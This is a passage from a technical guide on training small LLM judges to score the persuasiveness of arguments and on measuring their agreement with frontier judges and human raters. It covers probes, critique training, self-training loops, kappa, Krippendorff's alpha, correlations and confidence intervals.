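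They let the model write its verdict, or compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or used a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers for the last token of the prompt, h, and computes the probability of a yes as

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training adjusts only w and b, minimising −ln s when GPT-4o's verdict was yes and −ln(1 − s) when it was no. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned the model itself on GPT-4o's verdicts and repeated all three readings. The table gives accuracy for the general questions and macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the yes and no answers, for the science questions.

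| Reading | General, before | General, after fine-tuning | Science, before | Science, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.443 | 0.708 |
| Token probabilities | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.449 | 0.520 |
| Probe | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.828 |

The probe was far better than the other two on the untrained model. After fine-tuning, the written verdict did better than the probe on the general questions, but not on the science questions.

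The poor results for token probabilities don't show that training them would fail, because fine-tuning never trained the probabilities that the test used. The model learned to write verdicts for a whole list of criteria in a row, while the test asked about one criterion at a time. The probe's advantage also shrinks in larger models. With eight billion parameters and no fine-tuning, the three readings scored 0.888, 0.907 and 0.914 on the general questions, although the gap on the science questions stayed wide (0.609, 0.756 and 0.864).

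A probe makes a good second baseline for the project because it costs almost nothing. Xie and colleagues' reached 0.805 on the science questions after training on only 100 of them, and 0.834 after 1,000. For scores from 0 to 9, the researcher replaces the classifier with a weighted sum and minimises

Σ (w·h + b − y)² + α Σ w²

over the training arguments. The second term keeps the weights small. It is necessary because a model of this size may produce 4,096 numbers per token, more than there are arguments to learn from, and without the term the probe could fit every training score exactly and still fail on new arguments. If the probe matches a fully trained judge on held-out topics and writers, fine-tuning adds nothing.

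### Writing a critique before the score

The last design has the judge give its reasons first. In imitation training, the model learns to reproduce a critique c and the score that follows it, with the loss

−Σ ln p(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

If the critique has 300 tokens, the score is one term out of 301, so the model learns mostly to write like the frontier judge. *TRACT* (2025) corrects this by adding the squared error of the expected score after the critique:

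(E(c) − y)² − λ ln p(c, y),

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. It also trains in two stages. A first model learns from critiques by another model, then writes its own critiques of the training texts. The final model trains on these, paired with the original scores. This makes training resemble use, since the finished judge will have to score on the basis of its own critiques.

Asking the frontier judge for a 300-token critique in one call per argument adds about $36 to the cost of the 3,000 scores. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a developer's report on a judge with eight billion parameters, describes another way to get critiques. The developer started from existing scores and had a model argue for each one, then for a wrong score two points away. Training raised the probability of the right critique and score relative to the wrong ones. The judge's correlation with the reference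 scores for a set of conversations rose from 0.505 to 0.746. This took 577,000 examples and 16 hours on eight H100 processors, about $700 at the price quoted earlier. Critiques written to fit a known score may read well without containing the actual reasons for it.

Reinforcement learning can train the judge without example critiques to copy. The judge writes several critiques of the same text, a formula rewards each one based on the score it led to, and training makes the critiques with higher rewards more likely. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges with three and seven billion parameters to score two answers to a question from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's scores as the reference. A reply earned 1 point for the correct format and 2 for ranking the answers in the same order as GPT-4. It earned another 1 point if both scores matched GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the order was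 right and the scores were off by no more than 2 in total. It earned a further 0.2 if the order was right and the gap between its scores was at least as large as GPT-4's.

That last rule also gives a higher reward for exaggerating the difference between two scores. If GPT-4 gave 7 and 4, a judge that gives 8 and 4 gets a reward of 3.8, but one that gives 6 and 4 gets 3.6, although both are off by one point. This is harmless for picking a winner but bad for comparing average scores, which the project does.

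Reinforcement learning did little to help the seven-billion-parameter judge copy a frontier judge. It agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of test pairs, compared with 82.0% for the same model after imitation training. The difference was larger on a separate set with human labels (78.3% against 73.6%).

Zhang and colleagues found much the same with judges that score one text at a time. An ordinary reward of 1 for the exact score and 0 otherwise treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the answer is 5. They used a reward based on the expected score instead, which is

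−(E(c) − y)² + λ ln p(y | c).

The table gives the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and the reference scores after the model was trained on about 100,000 examples. The last column averages three benchmarks that differ from the training data.

| Training | Same kind of text as in training | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Imitation, one stage | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Imitation, two stages (*TRACT*) | 0.95 | 0.53 |
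| Reinforcement, exact score only | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement, expected score | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Reinforcement learning with the new reward did best on unfamiliar texts but slightly worse than two-stage imitation on familiar ones. The project will use its judge on arguments by the same ten writers, mostly on topics from the training set, so the middle column is more relevant.

None of these comparisons includes a judge trained without critiques, so they don't show whether the critiques help. Other evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps is mixed. In the conceptual-reasoning study, the untrained Qwen model had an error of 0.108 when it replied immediately with a digit and 0.100 when it reasoned first. Laddha and colleagues found that Phi-4-Reasoning, which always reasons before it replies, did far better than Phi-4 on conversations (0.57 against 0.21) but slightly worse on summaries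 (0.48 against 0.52).

Writing critiques also slows the judge down, because a model writes tokens one at a time but reads a prompt nearly all at once. But a judge like Zhang and colleagues' needs to write only one critique per text, since averaging ten raised the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681.

### Choosing a design

| Design | When to choose it | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
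| Untrained model with a probe | It matches the trained designs on held-out arguments | Access to the model's internal numbers | May miss what fine-tuning would add |
| Encoder with a numerical output | There are millions of short texts and the question will not change | Its own training code | Can't follow a new instruction |
| Digit probabilities | There are a few thousand scores and nobody needs reasons | An open-weight model and an adapter | Gives no explanation |
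| Critique, by imitation | People will read the reasons, or digit probabilities do poorly | A critique for every training score | Slow, and the reasons may not explain the score |
| Critique, by reinforcement | The judge will meet unfamiliar texts | Several powerful processors and a carefully chosen reward | The reward can distort the scores |

Digit probabilities are the natural choice for the example project because the 3,000 arguments already have five scores each, the ordinary loss is enough, and scoring all 100,000 arguments with one call each costs about $12. The researcher should fit the probe first, then train the adapter, and compare both with the untrained model on the same held-out arguments. A critique is worth trying only if the adapter's agreement falls well below 0.97, the maximum that the noise in the frontier scores allows.

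## Training with few or no frontier scores

A researcher may have no frontier scores to train on, because the provider forbids training on them or the texts are too private to send out. In self-training, the small model produces its own training labels instead. This has worked well on questions with right answers, but it is much less suited to persuasiveness.

### The self-training loop

The loop needs pairs of texts in which the researcher knows the better one from how the pair came about. For example, a model could rewrite one of the project's arguments to be less persuasive, and the original would count as the better text. Each round then has three steps:

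1. The small model reads each pair, writes its reasons and picks the better text, usually several times.
2. A filter discards every judgment that contradicts the known order.
3. The researcher trains the model on the remaining judgments, reasons included.

The trained model judges the pairs again in the next round, and more of its judgments should pass the filter.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, made such pairs without asking a model to write badly. A model answered a user's question, then wrote a slightly different question and answered that one well. The second answer is competent but doesn't fit the original question. A judge trained on these pairs scored 83.8 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 80.7 for one trained on pairs made by asking directly for a bad answer.

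Wang and colleagues made pairs for 20,582 reasoning questions and sampled 15 judgments of each pair. They kept one judgment that matched the known order, or dropped the pair if none did. The table shows the percent accuracy of their judge, Llama-3-70B.

| Test | Untrained | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
| HelpSteer2, human ratings of chatbot answers | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 |
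| MT-Bench, human preferences | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

On RewardBench, the loop did slightly better than the same training with human preferences (87.0), but agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about one point. Wang and colleagues tested no smaller model and left the scoring of single texts to later work.

In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) trained judges to score single texts. In their method, Self-J, a chat model answered 30,000 instructions and rated its own answers from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's answers as references. Ye and Ng combined each rating with a measure of the answer's similarity to the reference, then trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict the combined score without the reference. Across five chat models, the judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.53 for UltraRM, a judge of the same size trained on GPT-4's preferences.

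GPT-4 supplied the reference answers, the test scores and the 150 scores that set the weights, so the 0.59 doesn't directly measure agreement with people. The chat models' own ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.48 with a reference answer but only 0.11 without one. Persuasion has no reference answer, since two strong arguments for closing Mill Lane may have nothing in common.

### What later work added

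Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, ran the loop on an 11-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. They kept a judgment only if the model picked the right answer in both orders. Over four rounds, the share of data that passed rose from 19% to 43%, and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 38% to 54%. Accuracy on safety questions rose only from 32% to 33%, probably because none of the pairs contained harmful content for the model to learn from.

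In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) started from texts with yes-or-no labels and generated a counterpart to each with the opposite label, aiming to keep length and style the same. A separate model, rather than the one being trained, checked each pair. They then tested Qwen3-8B on single texts, using six criteria such as correctness. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

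| Training | Score on single texts |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Labelled single texts only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone hardly helped. One likely reason is that comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, since adding two points to every argument's score leaves every comparison unchanged. The project needs scores from 0 to 9, so training would need some scored arguments even with a perfect set of pairs.

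### Drawing out an ability the model already has

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), a method based on the idea that an untrained model can already predict a judge's scores fairly well. The model answers a prompt, then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

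SEE alternates between reinforcement learning and distillation. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the reward rises with the quality of the answer and the accuracy of the predicted scores. In the distillation phase, the researchers replace the predictions with GPT-5.4's scores and train the model on those digits alone. They select up to 400 answers for this phase, balanced across high and low scores. The cycle runs 15 times.

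Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy as (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error, in points, across the five qualities. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation only | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.731 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.517 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
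| WildBench 2 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.609 |

On HelpSteer2, the typical error fell from about 1.8 points to about 1.3. The untrained figures are less impressive than they look, because if GPT-5.4's scores lay 1.5 points from their typical value on average, a model that always predicted that value would get about 0.69. But after training, the model stayed accurate for very low and very high scores, which a constant guess could not do.

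SEE used 160 different prompts, compared with about 5,000 for reinforcement learning alone, but it would not reduce the number of frontier scores the example project needs. Over 15 cycles, with eight answers to each prompt, SEE produced 19,200 answers, and GPT-5.4 had to score nearly all of them. The example project makes 15,000 frontier calls for its 3,000 arguments.

The model also predicted scores for its own answers, while the project's judge has to score other models' writing. Zhang and colleagues did not compare any scores with human ratings. The reinforcement learning phase has no obvious use here because the arguments already exist. That leaves training on the frontier judge's digits, which the project already does. An easy way to test the low-data idea is to train one judge on 160 of the 3,000 arguments and compare it with the full version on held-out topics.

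### Does "more persuasive" produce a more persuasive text?

For persuasiveness, the known order has to come from an instruction. Pauli and colleagues tested whether readers perceive the intended difference in their collection of rewritten pairs. For each pair, they compared the text that most annotators found more persuasive in style with the one that was meant to be more persuasive.

Agreement was substantial or almost perfect for every model and source when the instruction was to reduce persuasion, but lower for all three models and most sources when it was to increase persuasion. On replies from ChangeMyView, the source closest to the project's arguments, agreement was no better than chance. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the jargon in these replies made the task harder for both models and annotators.

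Part of the difference may arise because models tend to make text less persuasive when they rewrite it. When Pauli and colleagues asked LLaMA3 for plain paraphrases, annotators found them less persuasive than the originals on average. This tendency would make it easier for a model to lower a text's persuasiveness than to raise it.

A further problem is that this project scores judged strength, not style. The rewriting prompt suggested emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration. The Mill Lane argument has plenty of these, and it scores 8 for style but 3 for strength. An instruction can therefore change the style exactly as intended and still put the pair in the wrong order by judged strength.

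### What wrong orders do to the filter

Suppose the known order is wrong in a share w of pairs, and a single judgment picks the truly better text with probability a. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of wrong orders among the judgments that pass is

w(1 − a) / [(1 − w)a + w(1 − a)].

With w = 0.3 and a = 0.7, this is 0.09 / 0.58, or 16%. The filter removes 70% of the wrongly ordered pairs but also 30% of the correctly ordered ones, so the share of wrong orders only falls by about half. The result depends heavily on the rule. The table shows this for the same values of w and a, assuming that repeated judgments are independent.

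| A pair stays if | Pairs kept | Wrong orders among them |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment matches | 58% | 16% |
| Both of two judgments match | 37% | 7% |
| At least one of 15 matches | almost 100% | 30% |

With 15 attempts, the model almost always produces at least one judgment that matches the given order, even when that order is wrong, and training then teaches it to justify a wrong answer. Real judgments of the same pair resemble each other, so the last rule would remove somewhat more than this. When w is 0.5, as the ChangeMyView result suggests for requests to increase persuasion, the first rule leaves 30% wrong, which is the model's own error rate, so knowing the order adds nothing.

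Random errors don't necessarily ruin training. On questions with short answers, Lin and colleagues trained better judges by treating the model's most common answer as correct than by using the true answers, partly because more pairs passed the filter. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because the model can learn them.

Pauli and colleagues' pairs contain at least two surface cues, length and confident wording. The models that wrote the texts tended to make them longer when asked for more persuasion and shorter when asked for less, despite an instruction to keep the length similar. The words most typical of the more persuasive versions included "must", "truly" and "absolutely", while those most typical of the less persuasive versions included "might", "seems" and "possible". A judge could therefore match most of the intended rankings by preferring long, confident texts, and every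 round of the training loop would strengthen that preference.

### Errors that the model and the pairs share

The filter detects only disagreement between the model's judgment and the known order. Suppose a model adds bullet points when asked to strengthen an argument, then picks the version with bullet points when it judges the pair. The judgment passes the filter even if readers care little about bullet points.

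For the same reason, a rising pass rate shows that the model has become better at recovering how the pairs were made, but doesn't prove that it has become a better judge. A judge can also make the correct choice for bad reasons. Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a judge picked the right answer because of its style and missed a factual error in the other one.

A separate checking model, like the one Zangooei and colleagues used, catches mistakes specific to the small model. It may miss mistakes that models share, and Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another about persuasion more than they agreed with people.

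Better pairs can remove some of the shortcuts. The researcher can match the two texts for length, have the same model paraphrase both so that its style doesn't reveal the answer, and weaken an argument by removing evidence instead of emphasis. For example, the researcher could remove the figures from the Alder Road sentence but keep its tone. Each of these changes still relies on a guess about what readers find strong.

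### Spending the money on people instead

A self-training loop as large as Wang and colleagues' needs about 309,000 judgments per round. If each judgment takes 1,600 tokens of input and 300 of output, a round costs about $107 at the list price of Qwen3.5 9B, and five rounds cost about $535. At the project's assumed $0.50 per rating, $535 would pay for 1,070 human ratings, or three each for about 357 arguments.

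That is roughly the number of expert-rated critiques that trained the conceptual-reasoning judge. Ratings of persuasiveness are probably noisier, so for training it may be better to collect one rating for each of 1,070 arguments. Human ratings also place arguments on the 0 to 9 scale, which pairs can't do, and their errors don't come from the model being trained.

Pairs can be cheaper for people to judge. Pauli and colleagues' annotators earned about £20 an hour and took 37 minutes to judge 90 short pairs, so each judgment cost about £0.14. At that rate, three judgments on each of 400 short pairs would cost about £165 before platform fees and repeated work. The project's arguments are longer, so judging them would cost more.

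The two approaches can also work together. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites work by Ashok and May in which a small amount of human supervision was enough to guide a large amount of synthetic data. But Wang and colleagues saw only slight gains from mixing the two, and neither result concerns persuasion.

### When self-training is defensible

The example project should use its 3,000 frontier scores. Self-training makes sense when a researcher can't use such scores, can create differences between texts that readers reliably notice, and has some human ratings to set the scale. It suits persuasive style better than judged strength, and weakening texts is safer than strengthening them. Belief change is a poor fit because no instruction guarantees that a text will change anyone's mind.

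Both self-training and distillation require a final test against human ratings, and self-training also requires people to check the pairs before training starts. For $150, three raters can each compare 100 pairs without knowing which text is the rewrite. The researcher should include pairs in which the intended winner is shorter or more cautious, and check the results separately for requests to make a text more persuasive and requests to make it less persuasive. If the majority picks the intended text in 85 of the 100 pairs, the 95% interval is about 77% to 91%.

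A low result can come from disagreement among raters even when the order is right. If people were as divided as they were over the plastics arguments, a majority of three raters would confirm even a perfect order only about 75% of the time. Adding raters per pair can show whether the order is wrong or the raters are divided, and the researcher should leave the pairs out of training until that is clear.

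## Measuring agreement

The researcher now has a trained small judge and 400 held-out arguments. Each argument has ratings from three people and a score from the frontier judge, averaged over five calls. Once the small judge has scored the arguments too, the researcher can compare the two judges with each other, and each judge with the human raters, on the same texts.

### Why one comparison is not enough

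The project depends on the small judge's agreement with people. If that figure is low, the researcher needs two others to know what to fix. The small judge's agreement with the frontier judge shows whether training worked, and the frontier judge's agreement with people shows whether its scores were worth copying.

The other two correlations limit the small judge's correlation with people but don't determine it. Suppose the small judge correlates at 0.9 with the frontier judge, and the frontier judge at 0.6 with people. By the formula given at the start, the small judge's correlation with people can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Raising the first correlation from 0.9 to 0.97 only narrows the range to between 0.39 and 0.78. If all three correlations are measured on the same texts and the third is calculated to be outside the range, some scores have probably been matched to the wrong arguments.

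As on ChangeMyView, judges can agree well with each other but poorly with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. They agreed with each other far more (an alpha of 0.41) than three human annotators did (0.09), but each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score.

People's agreement with each other is therefore a necessary fourth figure. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all four figures for 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On how acceptable the language was, the correlation was 0.356 between two judges, 0.357 between two people, and only 0.207 between a judge and a person. On whether the answer met the requirements of the task, which raters could verify, it was 0.418 between a judge and a person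 and 0.474 between two people. Judging persuasiveness is more like judging whether language is acceptable than checking whether an answer meets requirements.

The comparison has to use the same reference for judges and people. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three raters instead of one rater at a time, agreement rose from 0.418 to 0.519. An average is less noisy than one person's rating, which is the only reason this figure is higher than the 0.474 between people. The fair method is the excluded-rater comparison described earlier for the frontier judge.

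Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on human labels for medical answers. Before training, the models' scores were about a third as spread out as people's, and afterwards they were slightly more spread out than people's. But their average correlation with people's scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.13, so a judge that uses the whole scale may still rank the texts wrongly.

### Percent agreement and kappa

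Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual proportions of each answer but assigned them at random.

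Suppose a different project only needs to know whether each text attempts to persuade. The small judge and the frontier judge each say "attempt" for 90 of 100 texts, and they agree on 88. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. The counts show why it is so low:

| | Frontier: attempt | Frontier: no attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Small: attempt** | 84 | 6 |
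| **Small: no attempt** | 6 | 4 |

The small judge agrees on only four of the ten texts that the frontier judge labels harmless. If both judges had labeled half the texts "attempt", the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

Kappa becomes unhelpful when one answer is very rare. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports a 2026 check of 100 edited texts in which two raters agreed 98% of the time on whether an edit had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0.00 because one rater had answered yes every time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) attributes most of its judges' negative kappas to the same problem, since the violations they were looking for were very rare. The researcher should publish the counts for all four combinations of the two raters' yes/no answers along with kappa, and add more texts of the rare kind if the decision depends on them.

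### Measures for scores from 0 to 9

Ordinary kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 3 and a 9. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, usually by squaring them:

κ_w = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij.

Here O_ij is the share of texts that one rater scored i and the other j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

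where D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data. Other versions of alpha replace the squared difference with a distance suited to categories or ranks. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits the human ratings here.

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

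r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two raters' scores and x̄ and ȳ their averages. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it only measures whether the order matches. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, Σ |x − y| / N, and the mean difference, Σ (x − y) / N, shows whether one rater scores higher overall.

A made-up example with ten arguments shows how far these measures can diverge. The frontier judge scores the arguments 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. One small judge adds a point to every score. Another gives 4 to the two arguments the frontier judge scored lowest, 6 to the two it scored highest, and 5 to the rest. A third gives the same scores as the frontier judge but swaps the 2 and the 8.

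| Measure | Adds a point | Avoids extremes | Swaps best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.86 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.85 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| Pearson | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.20 |
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mean difference | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

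The judge that adds a point would rank the ten writers perfectly, although it never matches a score. Its leniency does not affect the correlations, and they are only slightly lower for the judge that avoids extremes, even though that judge would shrink every gap between writers. The mean absolute error is nearly the same for all three judges. The last judge has the highest exact agreement and ordinary kappa, but with only ten texts, two terrible scores are enough to ruin its correlations.

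For the example project, the most useful pair of measures is Pearson's correlation for individual arguments and the mean difference for each writer. Exact agreement and ordinary kappa would require rounding the small judge's expected scores, which discards information. Further measures usually add little. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that Pearson's correlation, kappa and alpha gave broadly similar results and did little to identify the sources of disagreement.

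The mean difference can explain a large error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100 and compared their scores with the average of nine human ratings. Llama-3-8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and a mean difference of +23.0, so most of its error was leniency. Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller error of 18.6 points and a mean difference of +9.5. Subtracting a constant would not have made either judge reliable, because their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34. Yet both were highly repeatable, and Llama gave identical scores in all three runs for 97% of the answers.

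### Noise in the reference scores

With the figures assumed earlier, a single frontier call has a reliability of 0.74. A small judge that reproduced the frontier judge's long-run average for every argument would correlate at √0.74 ≈ 0.86 with single calls and at 0.97 with averages of five calls. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore close to the highest achievable against single calls, but well below it against averages of five.

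Dividing the observed correlation by this limit estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the reference scores. The correction matters more for human ratings. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.31, the average of three people's ratings has a reliability of 0.57, and no judge can be expected to correlate with that average at more than 0.76. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then correspond to about 0.79. The researcher should report both the observed and corrected correlations, because the reliability is itself an estimate and an error in it can push the corrected correlation above 1.

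A small judge trained on the frontier judge's scores can also appear more accurate than the frontier judge. If the frontier judge's long-run average correlates with human ratings at 0.6, its single calls correlate at only about 0.52. A small judge that had learned the long-run average would reach 0.6, even though all it had learned about persuasion came from the frontier judge. For a fair comparison, the researcher should compare the small judge with the frontier judge's five-call averages.

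### Agreement about writers

High agreement on individual arguments doesn't guarantee the right ranking of writers. Suppose the frontier judge gives writer A an average of 5.8 and writer B an average of 5.6, while the small judge gives them 5.5 and 5.7. The judges differ by only 0.3 points on A and 0.1 on B, but they rank the two writers in opposite orders.

This would barely show up in the usual measures. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for each writer's scores and 0.6 for the small judge's other errors, the two judges correlate at 0.92 across both writers' arguments, compared with 0.93 without the two shifts. The mean difference over all the arguments is only −0.1. Scoring more arguments doesn't help either, because with 10,000 per writer the random error in each average is already only about 0.015 points.

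Whether such shifts matter depends on how far apart the writers are. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) had thirteen judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. But two judges with mediocre agreement on individual answers ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. One of them was a program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text. Ranking was easy because the models differed widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

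*Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest for AI systems that make teaching videos. The judge could separate clearly weak entries from the rest, but it scored all ten finalists near the maximum of 5. Its ranking of the ten correlated with the audience's at −0.17, and the audience placed the two entries it ranked highest eighth and tenth. The ten writers in the example project may be just as hard to separate if they are all current models.

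### Intervals and related texts

A correlation estimated from a sample needs a confidence interval. The usual method converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts both results back to correlations. For r = 0.9 on 600 texts, the 95% interval is 0.88 to 0.91. For r = 0.6 on the 400 human-rated arguments, it is 0.53 to 0.66.

These intervals assume that every text is independent of the others. Arguments on one topic are not, because a judge that misunderstands a claim will probably misjudge all the arguments about it. If there are m texts per topic and the errors on a topic correlate at ρ, the sample is worth roughly

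n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent texts. With 600 texts on 30 topics and ρ = 0.2, that is 600 / 4.8 = 125, and the interval for r = 0.9 widens to between 0.86 and 0.93. Spreading the same 600 texts over more topics would make the estimate more precise at no extra cost.

A bootstrap doesn't require a guess at ρ. The researcher draws topics at random with replacement, keeps all the texts on each topic drawn, and recalculates the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these correlations form the interval. Tiwari resampled individual answers even though each question had three, so the published intervals may be too narrow.

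The bootstrap is also the right way to compare the two judges. In every repetition, the researcher calculates both correlations and records the difference, and these differences give an interval. Both judges scored the same arguments, so much of the sampling error affects them equally. Suppose the frontier judge correlates with people at 0.60 (interval 0.53 to 0.66) and the small judge at 0.55 (0.48 to 0.61). These separate intervals overlap heavily, but if the judges correlate with each other at 0.9, the interval for the difference is about 0.01 to 0.09, and the small judge is detectably worse.

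### Can the judge stand in for a person?

Correlation has no natural threshold above which a judge can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model can replace them. The test requires at least three people to rate the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are often enough.

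The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the judge is closer to the others. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference. Suppose three raters give the Mill Lane argument 2, 3 and 5, and the judge gives it 3.

| Left-out rating | Other ratings | Judge's distance | Left-out rater's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
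| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 2.24 | judge |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | tie |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 2.55 | judge |

For each rater, the researcher then calculates the share of texts on which the judge was at least as close as the rater (p_J) and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge (p_H). The judge beats the rater if p_J is significantly greater than p_H − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if, after a correction for testing several raters, it beats at least half of them, which means at least two out of three.

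Suppose the judge is closer than each rater on 50 of 100 texts, further away on 42 and tied on 8. With ε = 0.1, each comparison has a p-value of about 0.03, just above the corrected threshold, so the judge fails. With the same proportions on 400 texts, it passes easily. Failing on a small sample therefore doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person.

The test has a serious weakness when people disagree as much as they do about persuasion, because a judge that gives every argument the same average score can pass it. If ratings follow a bell curve and one person's reliability is 0.3, this useless judge is closer to the other two raters than the left-out person is on 58% of texts, and it would usually pass with 100 texts. It has the advantage whenever one person's reliability is below 0.5, because noise then tends to put each person's score further from the others' scores than the average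 is.

Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' results. On ratings of summaries, Mistral-7B was at least as close to the other raters as the left-out rater was more often than any other model, although its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.12. On one of the four criteria, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral was the only model that also gave mostly top scores. The researcher should therefore also run the test on a judge that always gives the same score. If that judge passes, the small judge's pass isn't evidence that it agrees with people. Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of the test that uses ranks instead of scores, which suits projects where only the order matters.

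The original test requires the same people to rate many of the same texts, which crowdsourcing rarely provides. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each of several hundred rounds, it draws a random sample of texts, with three human ratings for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one rating per text with the judge's and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10% in at least 95% of rounds.

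One of the twenty data sets was Anthropic's persuasion study, which had three human ratings for each argument. Human alpha was 0.31, and a judge had to keep it at about 0.24 or higher to pass. None of the eleven judges did. The best two, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lowered it to 0.18, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.06. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants a judge to predict belief change. They are weaker evidence about whether a judge can predict how strong people think an argument is, which Anthropic didn't measure.

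Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 texts and a human alpha of at least 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. The plastics arguments have an alpha of 0.118, which is below the recommended minimum.

A judge can also pass overall but fail with one group of readers. On chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. In the example project, the obvious groups are people who already support a policy and people who oppose it. Testing each group separately takes three ratings per argument from that group.

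### Labelling the disagreements

If the 400 arguments leave it unclear which of two judges is closer to people's ratings, rating more arguments at random wastes effort, because the judges will agree on most of them. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, used a better design to choose between DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 for marking answers to financial questions as right or wrong. Both judges marked the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled those 252 answers, plus another 252 on which the judges had agreed, without seeing either judge's verdict.

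Disagreements made up half of the labelled answers but only 8.4% of the full set, so the researchers weighted the two groups accordingly:

agreement = 0.084 × a_d + 0.916 × a_s,

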